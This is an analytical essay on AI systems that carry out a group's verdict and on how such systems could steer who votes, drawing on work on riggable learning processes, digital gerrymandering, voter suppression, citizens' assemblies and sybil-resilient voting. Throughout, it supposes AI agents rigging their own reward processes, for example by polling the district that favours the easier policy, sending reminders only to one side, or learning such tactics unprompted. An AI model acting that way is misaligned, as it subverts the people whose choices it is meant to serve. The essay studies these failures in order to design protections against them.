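When all four combinations of the parents' answers are equally likely, the child can't make "banker" more likely, so the process is unriggable. But it is still influenceable. In the world where the mother would say "banker" and the father "doctor", a child who asks the mother learns that banking is certainly correct, while a child who asks the father learns the same about medicine. The two careers can't both be certainly correct in one world, so the answer depends partly on whom the child asked.

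An agent may even give up reward to rig a process. Suppose asking the mother loses the child one point whichever career is correct. If the mother is certain to say "banker" and the father "doctor", the child still asks her, because that yields 9 points rather than 1. Yet asking the father is better by both reward functions, since a would-be banker would get 10 instead of 9 and a would-be doctor would get 1 instead of 0.

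Armstrong and colleagues also tested simple learning agents in a small grid, where the agent was meant to walk to a parent and then to some money (for banking) or a stethoscope (for medicine). Each step reduced the reward by 0.1. In one version, both parents would certainly say "doctor", but an agent that asked neither treated the two careers as equally likely to be correct. The agent learned to go straight to the money without asking. Its expected reward was 4.9, but its reward under the answer the parents would have given was −0.1. Similarly, if one policy is much easier than the other, a system that expects a vote for the harder one can have a reason to avoid holding the vote.

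### Polling one of two districts

The parent example can easily be adapted to participation. Suppose the forum's users live in two equally large districts, North and South, and the system can poll only one. As before, the system scores 0.6 if the verdict is A and 0.95 if it is B.

If North is known to prefer B and South to prefer A, the system polls North. It gains 0.35 points by choosing who takes part, without changing any resident's opinion, so the process is riggable. If the districts always agree, the choice makes no difference to the verdict. If each district is equally likely to prefer A or B, independently of the other, the system's expected score is 0.775 whichever it polls, so it has no reason to favour either.

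But in this last case the districts still disagree half the time, so the verdict depends on which one the system polls. It might choose North only because polling there is cheaper. In the grid experiment, when the parents' answers were independent, the agent likewise asked the father because he was closer. Armstrong and colleagues had stipulated that the mother's answer was correct, and by that standard the agent earned 2.45 on average, compared with 5.0 for an agent that treated only her answer as correct.

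Another of the paper's examples shows a problem beyond arbitrary choices. A coin decides whether an agent plays chess as white or black, and the agent gets a reward if its side wins. Before the toss, the agent can reverse the reward, so that it gets the reward if its side loses, but it can't reverse the colour it plays. Either way, white and black are equally likely to be the side whose victory earns the reward, so the process is unriggable. But the agent will reverse the reward, because losing at chess is much easier than winning.

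The same thing can happen with districts. Suppose a storm will damage either Elm Park or Oak Park, with equal probability, and the system will have to clean whichever park the voters choose. Residents of North want the damaged park cleaned because it needs the work more. Residents of South want the other park cleaned so that at least one is ready for the summer fair. The system has to pick which district to poll before the storm. Whichever it picks, each park has a 50% chance of being chosen, so the process is unriggable. But by polling South, the system ensures that it will only have to clean the undamaged park, which is easier.

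An uninfluenceable process would rule this out, because the right park to clean could not depend on which district the system polled. Armstrong and colleagues prove that every unriggable process has an uninfluenceable counterpart with the same expected reward function after every history, but the counterpart can involve goals that nobody chose. For the child facing four equally likely combinations, in one such counterpart, if both parents would answer "banker", the correct goal is one and a half times the banker reward minus half the doctor reward.

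### Applying the conditions to the vote

In the vote among 1,000 people, the system can change the winner from A to B by reminding only B's supporters to vote, so the process is riggable. Any other method that changes the probability that A wins also makes the process riggable, including deleting A's supporters from the list, giving them a longer form and persuading them to switch sides.

Unriggability is a property of the whole arrangement, so a vote that the system *could* change is riggable even if the system never changes it. To make the vote unriggable, the designer has to remove every option that would change the expected verdict.

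Uninfluenceability would require a larger change. The designer could define the correct policy as the one that most eligible voters preferred on a date before the system started. The votes would then only be evidence of that preference. A system that knew each side's turnout would gain nothing from selective reminders, because it could correct for their effect. For example, 300 votes at 50% turnout indicate 600 supporters of A, and 320 votes at 80% turnout indicate 400 supporters of B.

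But the verdict would then come from the system's estimate rather than directly from the votes, and a real system would not know each side's turnout exactly. Armstrong and colleagues point out that designers of uninfluenceable processes must settle a great deal in advance, and that a process people can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable. They also propose a method based on what people would have answered if the system had behaved differently.

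### When the condition forbids a reminder to everyone

Unriggability can also rule out changes that many people would welcome. Suppose A's supporters are usually less likely to vote, and a reminder sent to all 1,000 people raises turnout by 30 percentage points on each side.

| | Turnout among A's 600 supporters | Turnout among B's 400 supporters | Votes for A and B | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
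| No reminders | 30% | 50% | 180 to 200 | B |
| Reminders to everyone | 60% | 80% | 360 to 320 | A |

The reminder treats everyone alike, and the result now matches what most of the eligible body prefers. But the reminder changes the verdict, so the process is riggable if the system can choose whether to send it.

Even a reminder that leaves the mix of voters unchanged can violate the condition. In the close version of the vote, 510 people prefer A and 490 prefer B. If each person votes independently with a probability of 50%, and a coin settles ties, A wins about 74% of the time. If a reminder raises everyone's probability of voting to 80%, A wins about 90% of the time. Each side's share of the expected vote stays the same, but with more people voting, chance is less likely to overturn the majority.

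A designer could allow a small change in the expected verdict, and Armstrong and colleagues suggest studying processes that are "almost unriggable". But to permit the universal reminder in this example, the designer would have to allow a change of 16 percentage points. The system could then also selectively mobilize about seven extra voters for B, which would reduce A's chance of winning from 74% to about 58%.

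The designer could also take the decision away from the system by programming the platform to remind everyone automatically. Because the reminder would go out whatever the system did, the vote could be unriggable. But the same is true of any fixed procedure, including an unfair one. If the operator programs the platform to remind only B's supporters and the system can't alter this, B wins whatever the system does, so the vote is unriggable.

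## Which changes in participation are objectionable

Unriggability can forbid a reminder to everyone but permit reminders programmed to reach only B's supporters. Most people would approve of the first and object to the second, because it is an attempt to choose who votes rather than to get people to vote. A constraint that matches these judgments therefore needs a standard for telling good changes in participation from bad ones.

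### Six test cases

Suppose again that 600 of 1,000 people prefer A and 400 prefer B. In each case below, the platform changes the verdict without changing anyone's view of the two policies.

| Case | What the platform does | Votes for A and B otherwise | Votes as a result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Universal reminder | Reminds everyone, but B's supporters respond much more | 300 to 200 | 312 to 320 |
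| Evening session | Adds an evening session for shift workers, who usually vote less | 180 to 200 | 300 to 200 |
| Selective reminder | Sends true reminders only to predicted B supporters | 300 to 200 | 300 to 320 |
| Long form | Gives predicted A supporters a twenty-minute form instead of a two-minute one | 300 to 200 | 198 to 200 |
| False date | Tells predicted A supporters the wrong closing date | 300 to 200 | 180 to 200 |
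| Engagement feed | Tunes its feed for clicks, which drives A's supporters off the platform, though nobody intends this | 300 to 200 | 192 to 200 |

In the evening session case, half of A's supporters work shifts. Normally, 10% of these shift workers would vote, compared with 50% of everyone else. The session raises the shift workers' turnout to 50%.

### Baum's taxonomy and three tests

*Manipulating Aggregate Societal Values to Bias AI Social Choice Ethics* (Baum, 2024) surveys ways to bias an AI system that follows a society's values. Baum counts as manipulation any action that changes the society's combined values so that they better suit the person acting. Teaching ethics can count as manipulation in this sense, and he thinks it is usually good, so the term doesn't imply blame.

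The result depends on *standing* (who counts as a member of the society), *measurement* (how the system finds out what each member values) and *aggregation* (how it combines their values). Someone can interfere with the design of the system or with what happens once the design is fixed. Baum gives these examples:

| | Interfering with the design | Interfering after the design is fixed |
|---|---|---|
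| Standing | Give standing only to allies | Kill rivals |
| Measurement | Ask loaded questions | Forcibly assimilate rivals |
| Aggregation | Gerrymander | None, because he treats all tampering with aggregation as a change of design |

Turnout fits this taxonomy awkwardly. Baum lists telling rivals the wrong voting day and refusing employees time off to vote as manipulations of standing. But he also says democracies give standing to everyone eligible, and a person who misses a vote because of a false date is still eligible. When he later discusses preventing people from voting, he says their values go unmeasured. Distinguishing the people who are eligible from those who participate removes the difficulty, because a false date reduces only the number of participants, while killing people reduces both groups.

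Baum then proposes three tests, any of which can make a manipulation good or bad:

- **Legal:** whether an existing social choice process, such as a democratic legislature, supports or opposes it
- **Procedural:** whether it gives the process better or worse standing, measurement or aggregation
- **Independent:** whether it is good or bad under an ethical theory that doesn't rely on social choice

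The procedural test alone can't explain why killing people to change a result is objectionable. Suppose a system serves all living adults, and someone kills 201 of A's supporters. B now has a majority of the living, 400 to 399, and would win even if everyone voted. Under the procedural test this is neutral, because the dead no longer have standing and the system can still count everyone who does. The killing fails the legal test where a society has democratically outlawed it, but an authoritarian country may have no such law. The objection then has to come from an independent theory.

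Baum's argument also applies to killings that happened long ago. Indigenous peoples tend to place more value on nonhumans and future generations than other populations, and without genocide they would be a much larger share of humanity. An AI system that gives equal weight to everyone now alive would therefore reflect the effects of those killings.

A group can't avoid the problem by voting on which manipulations are fair, because the result would depend on who took part. Baum concludes that designers need a separate ethical standard.

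His tests alone don't settle all six cases. The procedural test rules out the false date, which stops eligible people who want to vote from doing so. The selective reminder prevents nobody from voting. It could still make measurement worse, but the test gives no way to decide whether hearing from 80% of one side and 50% of the other is worse than hearing from half of each. The legal test doesn't help much either. In Nextgov's *How Facebook Could Tilt the 2016 Election* (2016), the Harvard law professor Jonathan Zittrain confirmed that no legal mechanism would stop Facebook from tilting an American election.

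### Four possible standards

A more specific standard could be based on the means used, the platform's intention, whether the platform selected people by their predicted vote, or the effect on the verdict. The table assumes that the platform wants B to win in the selective reminder, long form and false date cases, and only wants more people to vote in the universal reminder and evening session cases. Under the effect standard, any change of verdict is objectionable.

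| Case | Means | Intention | Selection | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Universal reminder | Acceptable | Acceptable | Acceptable | Objectionable |
| Evening session | Acceptable | Acceptable | Acceptable | Objectionable |
| Selective reminder | Acceptable | Objectionable | Objectionable | Objectionable |
| Long form | Objectionable | Objectionable | Objectionable | Objectionable |
| False date | Objectionable | Objectionable | Objectionable | Objectionable |
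| Engagement feed | Acceptable | Acceptable | Acceptable | Objectionable |

All four standards rule out the long form and the false date, so any of them would catch the crudest voter suppression.

### Judging by the means

In *What Is the Point of Political Equality?*, the philosopher Daniel Wodak (2024) thinks voter suppression by private citizens is wrong because it uses violence, intimidation, fraud or manipulation. He mentions the Ku Klux Klan's efforts to keep Black Americans from voting and recent AI-generated robocalls that impersonated a candidate and told the candidate's supporters not to vote. He compares these with campaigns that urged people not to vote in protest at candidates' policies on Palestine. Those campaigns also aimed to reduce turnout, but even people who disagreed with them wouldn't call them voter suppression.

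The selective reminder is acceptable by this standard, because every message is true and nobody faces a new obstacle. The philosopher Thomas Mitchell argues that targeting can be wrong even when a campaign uses only rational persuasion, since choosing who sees which arguments can mislead the audience. This is a good objection to showing each voter only the arguments likely to work on them, but it applies less well to a reminder that contains no argument and tells recipients what they need to know.

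Defaults are harder to judge by their means. Wodak imagines a country that automatically enrols most citizens to vote but requires one group to opt in by ticking a box. This takes almost no effort, but people tend to stay with the default, so the group would vote less. A platform could likewise register B's supporters automatically and ask A's supporters to tick a box. If only lies and burdens counted as objectionable, there would be very little wrong with this.

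### Digital gerrymandering

Zittrain (2014) describes a case very close to the selective reminder in his New Republic article *Facebook Could Decide an Election Without Anyone Ever Finding Out*. He imagines that Mark Zuckerberg favours a candidate and has Facebook show a voting prompt to tens of millions of users, but not to those whose "likes" suggest that they disagree with him. Zittrain calls this *digital gerrymandering*, after the practice of drawing electoral districts to favour one party. He uses the term for a site distributing information in a way that serves its own ideological agenda.

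Zittrain's definition combines selection with intention. He accepts that people with different politics may see different search results, as long as the algorithm is meant to give each of them what they want. Paste's *Digital Gerrymandering and the Dangerous Influence of the Internet on Politics* quotes a broader definition of his, under which the intermediary selects information "to meet its agenda rather than to serve its users". The broader definition better fits the forum system, which has no ideology and sends reminders because B is easier to satisfy. Neither definition clearly covers the engagement feed, which shows people what they click on.

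Digital gerrymandering is also hard to detect. When Google blacked out its logo in January 2012 to protest an online piracy bill, every visitor to the page could see it. A personalized feed has no standard version to compare it with. The people with the most reason to complain are those who didn't get the prompt, and they may never learn that it existed.

Zittrain nevertheless opposes a law against it. American companies have a constitutional right to present content as they see fit, and nobody claims that the prompt is false. He would encourage companies to become "information fiduciaries", with duties to their users like those of doctors and lawyers. They would stop personalizing content based on their own ideological goals, and might have to keep audit trails of how they use personal data. The scheme could be voluntary, with tax breaks or legal immunities for companies that join. Even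 without a law, a developer could accept such a duty when it promises to obey a group's verdict.

### Why intention is not enough

Wodak's main example comes from Australia, where voting is compulsory. In 1962, Parliament gave First Nations citizens the right to vote in federal elections but exempted them from the duty to enrol. The official reason was that nomadic people were hard to enrol, though many First Nations citizens weren't nomadic and other voters in the outback were also hard to enrol. Historians report that legislators feared a backlash if Aboriginal voters seemed to influence an election. The exemption lasted until 1983. National turnout was about 95%, and several accounts say the exemption made it significantly lower among First Nations citizens.

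Wodak thinks the intention made this worse, but that it would have been wrong even without the intention. A rule that formally treats everyone alike can be objectionable if it reduces a minority's participation, even if nobody intended it to.

Intentions are also easy to disguise. According to *Letters from a Fragmented Democracy*, defenders of American voter ID laws, purges of electoral rolls and polling-place closures often describe them as neutral administration, though these measures burden marginalized groups most. A platform could similarly say that its long form was a security check.

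The forum's AI system could learn to send selective reminders without being asked, so there may be no human intention to find. An investigator would then have to ask whether training favoured the reminders because of their effect on the verdict, which may be hard to establish.

### Selection and its proxies

A rule against selecting people by predicted vote avoids some of these difficulties. An auditor could check whether the notification system used predictions of how people would vote, without establishing anyone's motive. The rule also applies to a system that learned the behaviour by itself.

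However, it can't replace a ban on deception, because it would allow the platform to send a false date to all 1,000 people. A platform could also evade it by selecting on something that correlates with the vote. Nextgov reported in 2016 that the lack of a college degree was the best single predictor of support for Donald Trump in the Republican primary. Facebook could therefore have favoured one side by prompting only users with college degrees to vote, without predicting anyone's vote.

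If the rule also covers such proxies, it may forbid the evening session. All the shift workers in that example prefer A, so choosing shift workers finds A's supporters as effectively as predicting their votes would. One way to tell whether the platform wants to raise turnout or help A is to ask whether it would do the same for a group that voted just as rarely but preferred B. If it wouldn't, turnout is probably not its real reason.

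Opening the evening session to everyone would make this question less important, because the platform would not have to choose who gets help. Shift workers would probably still benefit most.

### Does political equality require help for some groups?

Whether the platform should provide the session depends partly on why shift workers don't participate. The Blog of the APA's *Is Compulsory Voting More Democratic* (2025) argues that high turnout is valuable only when people participate freely, but that unequal access to polling undermines an equal right to vote. If voting closes while shift workers are at work, the session removes a barrier to equal access.

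It is harder to say what a platform should do if people simply aren't interested in participating. Most philosophers who write about political equality think it requires an equal *opportunity* for influence. In an example Wodak takes from the philosopher Harry Brighouse, Julian is enthusiastic about politics while Sandy prefers to develop his psychic talents. Julian has more influence, but that seems fair because Sandy has chosen not to use his opportunity.

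Wodak argues instead for equal influence, citing the Australian exemption as evidence. He thinks the exemption plainly made First Nations citizens less equal, because it led them to vote less. Yet they could vote just as other citizens could, and they were also free to stay home. If only opportunity mattered, the exemption would have treated them at least as well as everyone else.

This supports addressing low turnout even where no barrier causes it. But Wodak doesn't want the state to choose which groups to encourage based on how motivated it thinks they are. Such judgments could stigmatize people, and officials would probably favour whoever was in power. The judgments could also be badly wrong. Wodak notes, for example, that many surveys suggest men vote more than women, while recent analyses of validated turnout data find the opposite. A lack of motivation may itself result from injustice,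 in which case leaving unmotivated people alone would make the injustice worse.

He prefers a duty to vote that applies to everyone. Chapman (2019) also defends compulsory voting, arguing that nearly universal turnout makes government more equally responsive to its citizens. *Why democrats can tolerate a systematic pattern of low and unequal turnout* disputes the claim that unequal turnout violates political equality and so justifies compulsion. The Blog of the APA objects that forcing people to attend only for the sake of the total uses them as a means.

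### When nobody meant to exclude anyone

The engagement feed is the clearest case for a standard based on effects. A loses because many of its supporters have left, even though the feed involves no lie, no partisan aim and no prediction of anyone's vote. But a standard that forbids every change of verdict also forbids the universal reminder and the evening session.

One could instead forbid only changes that move the verdict away from what most eligible people prefer. The evening session would then be acceptable, because it lets A's majority win. The universal reminder would still be objectionable, because B's supporters respond to it so much more than A's that B wins. But to apply this rule, the platform would need to know reliably what most eligible people prefer, and it would then have little need for a vote.

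A more workable approach treats the effect as a reason to repair the damage rather than to blame someone for it. Wodak holds that the state owes its citizens reasonable steps toward equal participation. If a platform has a similar duty, it may have done nothing wrong by tuning its feed, but once it learns that the feed has driven away many eligible voters, it should contact them by other means or delay the vote. If it does nothing, it knowingly accepts the narrower electorate. The same duty would lead it to follow up the universal reminder by contacting people who hadn't responded, whichever side they were on.

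### Parties mobilize their own supporters

Political parties openly choose whom to mobilize, which a ban on selection would forbid. They call likely supporters, offer them rides and leave their opponents' supporters alone. Wodak doesn't think such canvassing violates political equality, even when it focuses on a single partisan group. Chapman, in a chapter on the value of political parties, argues that creating partisanship is closely connected to mobilizing voters. She also thinks parties can make citizens feel able to act politically. A ban on all selective mobilization could therefore suppress some of the activity that makes people want to vote.

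In *An Adversarial Ethics of Campaigns and Elections*, Bagg and Tranvik explain why competition can excuse behaviour that would otherwise be wrong. A defence lawyer may cross-examine a truthful witness in a misleading way, but may not fabricate evidence. Elections are also competitive, and this competition is valuable because it makes it harder for any one faction to capture the state. If ethical candidates had to give up every questionable tactic that worked, they would cede elections to the least scrupulous. But the excuse has limits, because competition can also lead to an arms race that damages democracy.

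In the running example, competition can undo the harm. If B's party reminds its supporters and A's party does nothing, B wins by 320 to 300. If A's party responds with equally effective reminders, A wins by 480 to 320. This assumes that A's party finds out in time and can afford to respond, which is reasonable for two established parties in a public campaign.

They are much less reasonable when the platform sends the reminders. A's party can't see private notifications to other users or reply through a channel the platform controls. An AI system that serves the verdict also lacks the competitor's excuse, because staying neutral gives no advantage to an unscrupulous rival.

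Bagg and Tranvik point out that sports, trials and markets often rely on impartial officials to stop destructive tactics, but election campaigns have no such central authority to halt an arms race. A system that runs the vote and carries out the result is more like a referee, and should not also compete. Wodak similarly allows citizens to mobilize one side but says the state may not aim to make some citizens more motivated to vote than others.

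Wodak bases the state's duties on its obligation to treat citizens as equal coauthors of the law. A private company has a similar reason to treat a group's members equally when it promises that its system will obey the group's verdict, because that promise gives them a similar role in writing the system's rules. How strong that reason is depends on what the rules control. It is weaker for a forum that people can easily leave than for a system that allocates public housing.

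In *An Ethics of Campaign Advertising*, Mráz gives another reason why private intermediaries have duties in campaigns: they make the final decision about what reaches the audience and typically profit from political advertising. He would ban all targeted political advertising online. That would also restrict parties, which is more than is needed to keep an AI system neutral.

The parties' defence can still cover an AI system that acts openly for a party. A's party might use one to draft reminders and choose who receives them, and B's party might use another. If both use the same system, it should offer them the same service on the same terms. The defence no longer applies if that system also has to carry out the verdict and favours the party whose policy would be easier to implement.

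## Fixed electorates

If a group settles its electorate before an AI system can act, the system has fewer ways to choose who votes. The group can fix its roll, the list of people entitled to vote. It can go further by naming a panel to vote on everyone's behalf, or by having everyone on the roll vote.

Selective reminders reversed the result of the vote among 1,000 people, even though the roll was fixed, by changing which of them voted. A fixed roll stops a system from deleting A's supporters or enrolling extra supporters of B, but it doesn't ensure that everyone on the roll votes.

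A panel also fixes who participates. Suppose the group draws 101 of its 1,000 members by lot, of whom 61 prefer A and 40 prefer B. Reminding the other 899 people to vote would not change the result. If all 1,000 people vote, A wins by 600 to 400, and reminders cannot add any voters.

The table shows whether the platform's action in each of the six test cases could still change the verdict. It assumes that panelists, and people with a duty to vote, take part unless something stops them.

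| Case | Fixed roll | Fixed panel | Full participation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Universal reminder | Yes | No | No |
| Evening session | Yes | If panelists work shifts | If shift workers couldn't otherwise vote |
| Selective reminder | Yes | No | No |
| Long form | Yes | If panelists give up | If people give up despite the duty |
| False date | Yes | If panelists miss the vote | If people miss the vote |
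| Engagement feed | Yes | If panelists leave the platform | If nobody can reach the people who left |

A fixed roll does not prevent any of these changes. Panels and full participation make reminders useless, but a platform can still gain by stopping people from taking part.

### Drawing a panel by lot

A very small panel can get the answer wrong by chance. Meir calculates that if 60% of a population of 1,000 prefers A and three randomly chosen people vote, B wins about 35% of the time. With 101 voters, B wins less than 2% of the time. Meir also expects people on a small panel to be more willing to vote, because each vote counts for more. He sees a drawback in giving everyone else little reason to think about the issue.

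Citizens' assemblies bring together randomly chosen people to discuss a policy and make recommendations. Because organizers can't count on everyone they invite to come, they send out thousands of invitations, then draw the panel from those who accept, using quotas for characteristics such as age and education. An AI system that handled the invitations could influence who accepted before there was a panel whose membership could be held fixed.

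### When panelists drop out

Months can pass between the draw and the first meeting, and some panelists never arrive. Assos, Baharav and colleagues (2025), in *Alternates, Assemble! Selecting Optimal Alternates for Citizens' Assemblies*, examined records from three assemblies in the United States and 22 in Canada. Young people, Indigenous people, racial minorities, people in less permanent housing and people with the least education dropped out disproportionately often. The researchers think the likely causes are illness, childcare, work and transport problems, which people with fewer resources find harder to overcome.

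Organizers therefore keep alternates ready. They have to choose these alternates before they know who will drop out, because by the first day it is too late to recruit anyone. Some organizers select a second panel and pay its members to attend the first day. Others start with a larger panel, with extra people from the groups in which they expect dropouts.

Assos and colleagues propose a more systematic method:

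1. Estimate each panelist's chance of dropping out from the records of earlier assemblies. Their model multiplies a baseline by a factor for each of the person's characteristics.
2. Simulate 300 possible sets of dropouts by tossing a weighted coin for each panelist.
3. For a given group of alternates, find the best replacements for each simulated set of dropouts, and measure how far the repaired panel is from its quotas.
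4. Choose the group of alternates with the smallest average gap.

If *K* is the original panel, *D* the dropouts, *M* the alternates and *R* the replacements drawn from *M*, the method chooses *M* to minimize

average over *D* of min<sub>*R* ⊆ *M*, |*R*| ≤ |*D*|</sub> gap((*K* ∖ *D*) ∪ *R*)

The gap is a sum over all the quotas. Each quota adds the number of people the panel has too few or too many, divided by that quota's upper limit. If a panel should have 18 to 20 people under 35 but has 15, that quota adds 3/20, or 0.15.

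The researchers could train their model on only seven assemblies, because the others had recorded different characteristics. They first tested the method on actual dropouts from the three US assemblies. No method was best in all three. The full method seemed to do best in one assembly. In the other two, a version that gave every panelist the same chance of dropping out did better, although one of these had only a single dropout. The estimated chances were accurate only in the assembly where the full method did best.

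The method looked much better in simulations that treated the estimates as correct. With half as many alternates as panelists, it repaired the panels as well as organizers could have by choosing replacements from all the volunteers after seeing who dropped out. This test favours the method, which minimizes the same gap that the test measures. Small errors in the estimates do limited harm when the method minimizes the size of the gap, but they can do great harm when it only checks whether the panel meets every quota.

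The method assumes that panelists drop out independently of one another. That is reasonable for illness and childcare, but not if a system sends a false date to A's supporters. If 22 of the 61 panelists who prefer A miss the vote, B wins by 40 to 39. Replacing them with 22 people drawn at random from the whole group would add about 13 supporters of A and nine of B, so A would win by 52 to 49. The system could still make B win by causing about 27 of A's supporters to miss the vote. Alternates who shared the views of the people they replaced would fully restore A's lead, but organizers match people on characteristics that may not predict what someone thinks about A and B.

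Assos and colleagues warn that choosing alternates by a fixed calculation could also make selection easier to manipulate, for example by volunteers who misreport their characteristics. Organizers could draw lots among several good groups of alternates, but including more groups in the lottery would mean accepting some that repair the panel less well.

### Making everyone vote

Compulsory voting brings real elections closest to full participation. *Electoral and Policy Consequences of Voter Turnout* (Fowler, 2013) estimates its effects by comparing Australian states, which adopted it at different times. Before its introduction, wealthy citizens voted far more than working-class citizens. Compulsory voting raised turnout by 24 percentage points, and the Labor Party's shares of votes and seats rose by 7 to 10 points.

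In *Does compulsory voting increase support for leftist policy?*, Bechtel, Hangartner and Schmid studied Swiss referendums, which are closer to a group choosing between two policies. They report that compulsory voting with penalties raised support for left-wing positions by up to 20 percentage points, and argue that it mainly brings in people with low incomes.

Austria's nine states changed their compulsory voting laws at different times. In *Compulsory Voting, Turnout, and Government Spending*, Hoffman and colleagues analysed elections there from 1949 to 2010. They found that weakly enforced fines raised turnout by about 10 percentage points, but found no evidence that this affected election results or government spending. The people who voted because of the law were more likely to have no party affiliation and little interest in or information about politics.

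Higher turnout thus changed results only in some places. None of these studies tested whether compulsory voting stops anyone from steering turnout, but the Australian and Swiss findings show that who stayed home under voluntary voting made a large difference to the results.

Compulsion doesn't achieve full participation either. The Australia Institute's *Compulsory voting* (2020) reports that turnout in Australian federal elections had fallen to record lows and suggests considering fines that rise with income, as in Scandinavia. Voters can also hand in a blank ballot, so their views aren't counted even though they turned out.

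Compulsion raises a practical worry, apart from the objection that it uses citizens as a means. The Austrian findings suggest that many of the extra voters may have no real opinion. If they choose at random, they do little harm. In the vote among 1,000 people, the 500 who usually stay home would split evenly, and A would win by 550 to 450. But if they follow whatever the system last showed them, full participation makes persuasion easier. A group that makes everyone vote therefore still needs a constraint that protects preferences.

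A platform would also have difficulty enforcing a duty to vote, because it usually can't fine anyone. It could suspend non-voters' accounts, but this would shrink the eligible body, mainly by removing its least active members. If the AI system enforced the duty, it could pursue only the non-voters who prefer B, which would be selective mobilization again.

### How large a lead is safe

A large enough lead is safe even without full participation. Let *a* and *b* be the shares of the eligible body that prefer A and B, and let *q* be the share that doesn't vote. The worst case for A is that everyone who stays home prefers A. A then receives *a* − *q* and B receives *b*, so A still wins if

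*q* < *a* − *b*

If A leads by 60% to 40%, as in the vote among 1,000 people, A is certain to win as long as fewer than 20% of eligible voters abstain. This is true no matter who abstains or why, whether they were given a false date, were put off by a long form, or weren't interested.

How much support A needs depends on turnout:

| Turnout | Where turnout is about this high | Support that makes A certain to win |
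|---|---|---|
| 95% | Australian elections during much of the compulsory era | More than 52.5% |
| 73% | US company boards | More than 63.5% |
| 62% | US presidential elections at the top of Meir's range | More than 69% |
| 10% | Some participatory budgeting | More than 95% |

At the turnout that public consultations usually get, the guarantee therefore protects only near-unanimous groups.

Nobody observes *a* and *b* directly, but the vote count is sometimes enough to show that the winner has majority support. If the winner's lead is larger than the number of people who didn't vote, the winner would have won even if all of them had voted for the other side. A 620 to 300 victory with 80 abstentions passes this test, but a 300 to 200 victory with 500 abstentions doesn't, even though the winner in that example does have majority support.

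The guarantee also assumes that nobody changes their mind and that every vote comes from a real member. Each fake vote for B reduces A's lead by one, and each person who switches from A to B reduces it by two. Counting people instead of shares, A is certain to win if

abstentions + fake votes + 2 × switches < A's lead in the eligible body

With a lead of 200, 100 abstentions and 100 fake votes could produce a tie.

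### Fake voters

Computer scientists call fake or duplicate identities *sybils*. A voter roll is fixed only if nobody can add sybils to it, and an AI system that can open accounts could add a great many.

A platform can try to keep them out by asking for *proof of personhood*, evidence that each account belongs to a different person. It might inspect identity documents, scan faces or irises, ask members to vouch for one another, or require everyone to appear at the same time. Any of these can exclude real people, such as those who have no passport or don't want to give a company a scan of their eyes. If the AI system runs the check, it can be stricter with A's supporters. None of these checks stops a real person from selling the use of their account.

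### Rules that favour the status quo

Since some fake voters will probably get through, a group could make it harder for any vote to change things. Shapiro and Talmon (2019), in *Reality-Aware Social Choice*, argue that people should always be able to vote for the status quo. A yes-or-no vote always allows this, but a list of proposals may leave the status quo out, in which case whoever wrote the list has in effect vetoed it. Even when the status quo is on the list, a voting rule can ignore whether voters prefer it to the winner. In one example the paper takes from earlier work, a proposal wins with four first places out of nine, although the other five voters would rather change nothing.

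Meir, Shapiro and colleagues (2020), in *Sybil-Resilient Social Choice with Partial Participation*, turn this idea into a defence against fake voters and abstention. Their rule adds a number of artificial votes for the status quo before counting. They want it to meet two conditions:

- **Safety:** a proposal passes only if most genuine members prefer it, including those who didn't vote.
- **Liveness:** the genuine members who do vote can pass any proposal they all support, even if every fake voter opposes it.

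Let *f* be the number of fake voters, *n* the number of genuine members who abstain, *g* the number who vote, and *v* the number of added votes. In the worst case for safety, all the fake voters support the proposal and everyone who abstained opposes it. The added votes have to cancel both, so

*v* ≥ *f* + *n*

In the worst case for liveness, the *g* genuine voters face all the fake voters and all the added votes, so

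*v* < *g* − *f*

Some value of *v* meets both conditions only if *g* is more than 2*f* + *n*. If *σ* is the share of fake voters and *μ* the share of abstainers in the whole population, fakes included, this is the same as

3*σ* + 2*μ* < 1

Meir and colleagues prove that no rule can do better if it can't tell fake voters from real ones. They give 20% fake voters with 20% abstaining as an example that works, but this is exactly at the limit, where they prove that nothing works.

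Both conditions can be met with 100 fake voters, 300 genuine members who abstain and 600 who vote. In this case, 3 × 0.1 + 2 × 0.3 = 0.9, and any number of added votes from 400 to 499 works. The table shows how many of the 600 genuine voters a proposal needs in order to pass.

| | Fake voters support the proposal | Fake voters oppose it |
|---|---|---|
| No added votes | 251 | 351 |
| 400 added votes | 451 | 551 |

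Without added votes, a proposal can pass with the support of only 251 of the 900 genuine members. With 400 added votes it needs 451, which is a majority of the 900 even if everyone who abstained is against it. If all 600 genuine voters support a proposal, it passes by 600 to 500 despite the fake voters' opposition. But if only 550 of them support it and the fake voters don't, it fails, even if all 300 abstainers also favor it, which would bring its support to 850 of the 900 genuine members.

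With two options, adding votes is equivalent to requiring a larger majority. Here a proposal needs more than 550 of the 700 votes cast, or about 79%. Meir and colleagues show that with three or more options, of the two methods, only requiring a larger majority keeps the same guarantees.

The limit rules out most consultations because, even with no fake voters, it requires that fewer than half of the members abstain. Meir and colleagues mention a participatory budgeting vote in Cambridge, Massachusetts, in which only 7.5% of about 64,000 eligible people took part. They prove a more generous limit, 3*σ* + *μ* < 1, for when the people who vote are a random sample of the genuine members. But a group can't assume the sample is random if it worries that a system is choosing who votes.

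People who don't want to vote could delegate their vote instead. Meir and colleagues show that, with two options, this can work as well as full participation if every absent member delegates to someone who shares their view. But people who ignore a vote may not choose a delegate either, and a system could influence who does. Meir also cites experiments in which too many people delegated and the results were poor.

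A more basic problem is that safety protects people only from unwanted change. Suppose policy A is already in force when the forum system reminds B's supporters. With 380 people abstaining, safety requires adding 380 votes for A, so B loses by 680 to 320. If B is already in force, A's supporters need the extra votes instead. At 50% turnout, safety requires adding 500 votes for B, and A loses by 700 to 300 although most members prefer it. The system could then protect the easier policy by discouraging people from voting, without reminding anyone. The rules already in force for an AI system will often be the ones its developer wrote, so favouring the status quo may give the developer the advantage that the vote was supposed to remove.

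### Newcomers and earlier exclusions

Fixing the roll also leaves out anyone who joins later. Suppose another 400 people join the forum after the roll closes, and 320 of them prefer B. B now has 720 supporters and A has 680, but the roll still gives A a majority of 600 to 400. The newcomers have to follow a policy they had no say in, even though their votes would have changed it.

A fixed roll also preserves earlier exclusions. If Australia had frozen its federal roll in 1961, it would have kept out the First Nations citizens who gained the vote in 1962. Nobody could have manipulated the roll afterward, but it would still have been unfair.

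A group can reduce both problems by closing the roll for each vote and reopening it in between. But an AI system that runs a platform acts all the time, so it can influence who joins or leaves before the roll closes. If the engagement feed drives away 201 of A's 600 supporters before then, B wins by 400 to 399 even if everyone on the new roll votes. Closing the roll earlier gives the system less time to shape the membership but leaves out more newcomers.

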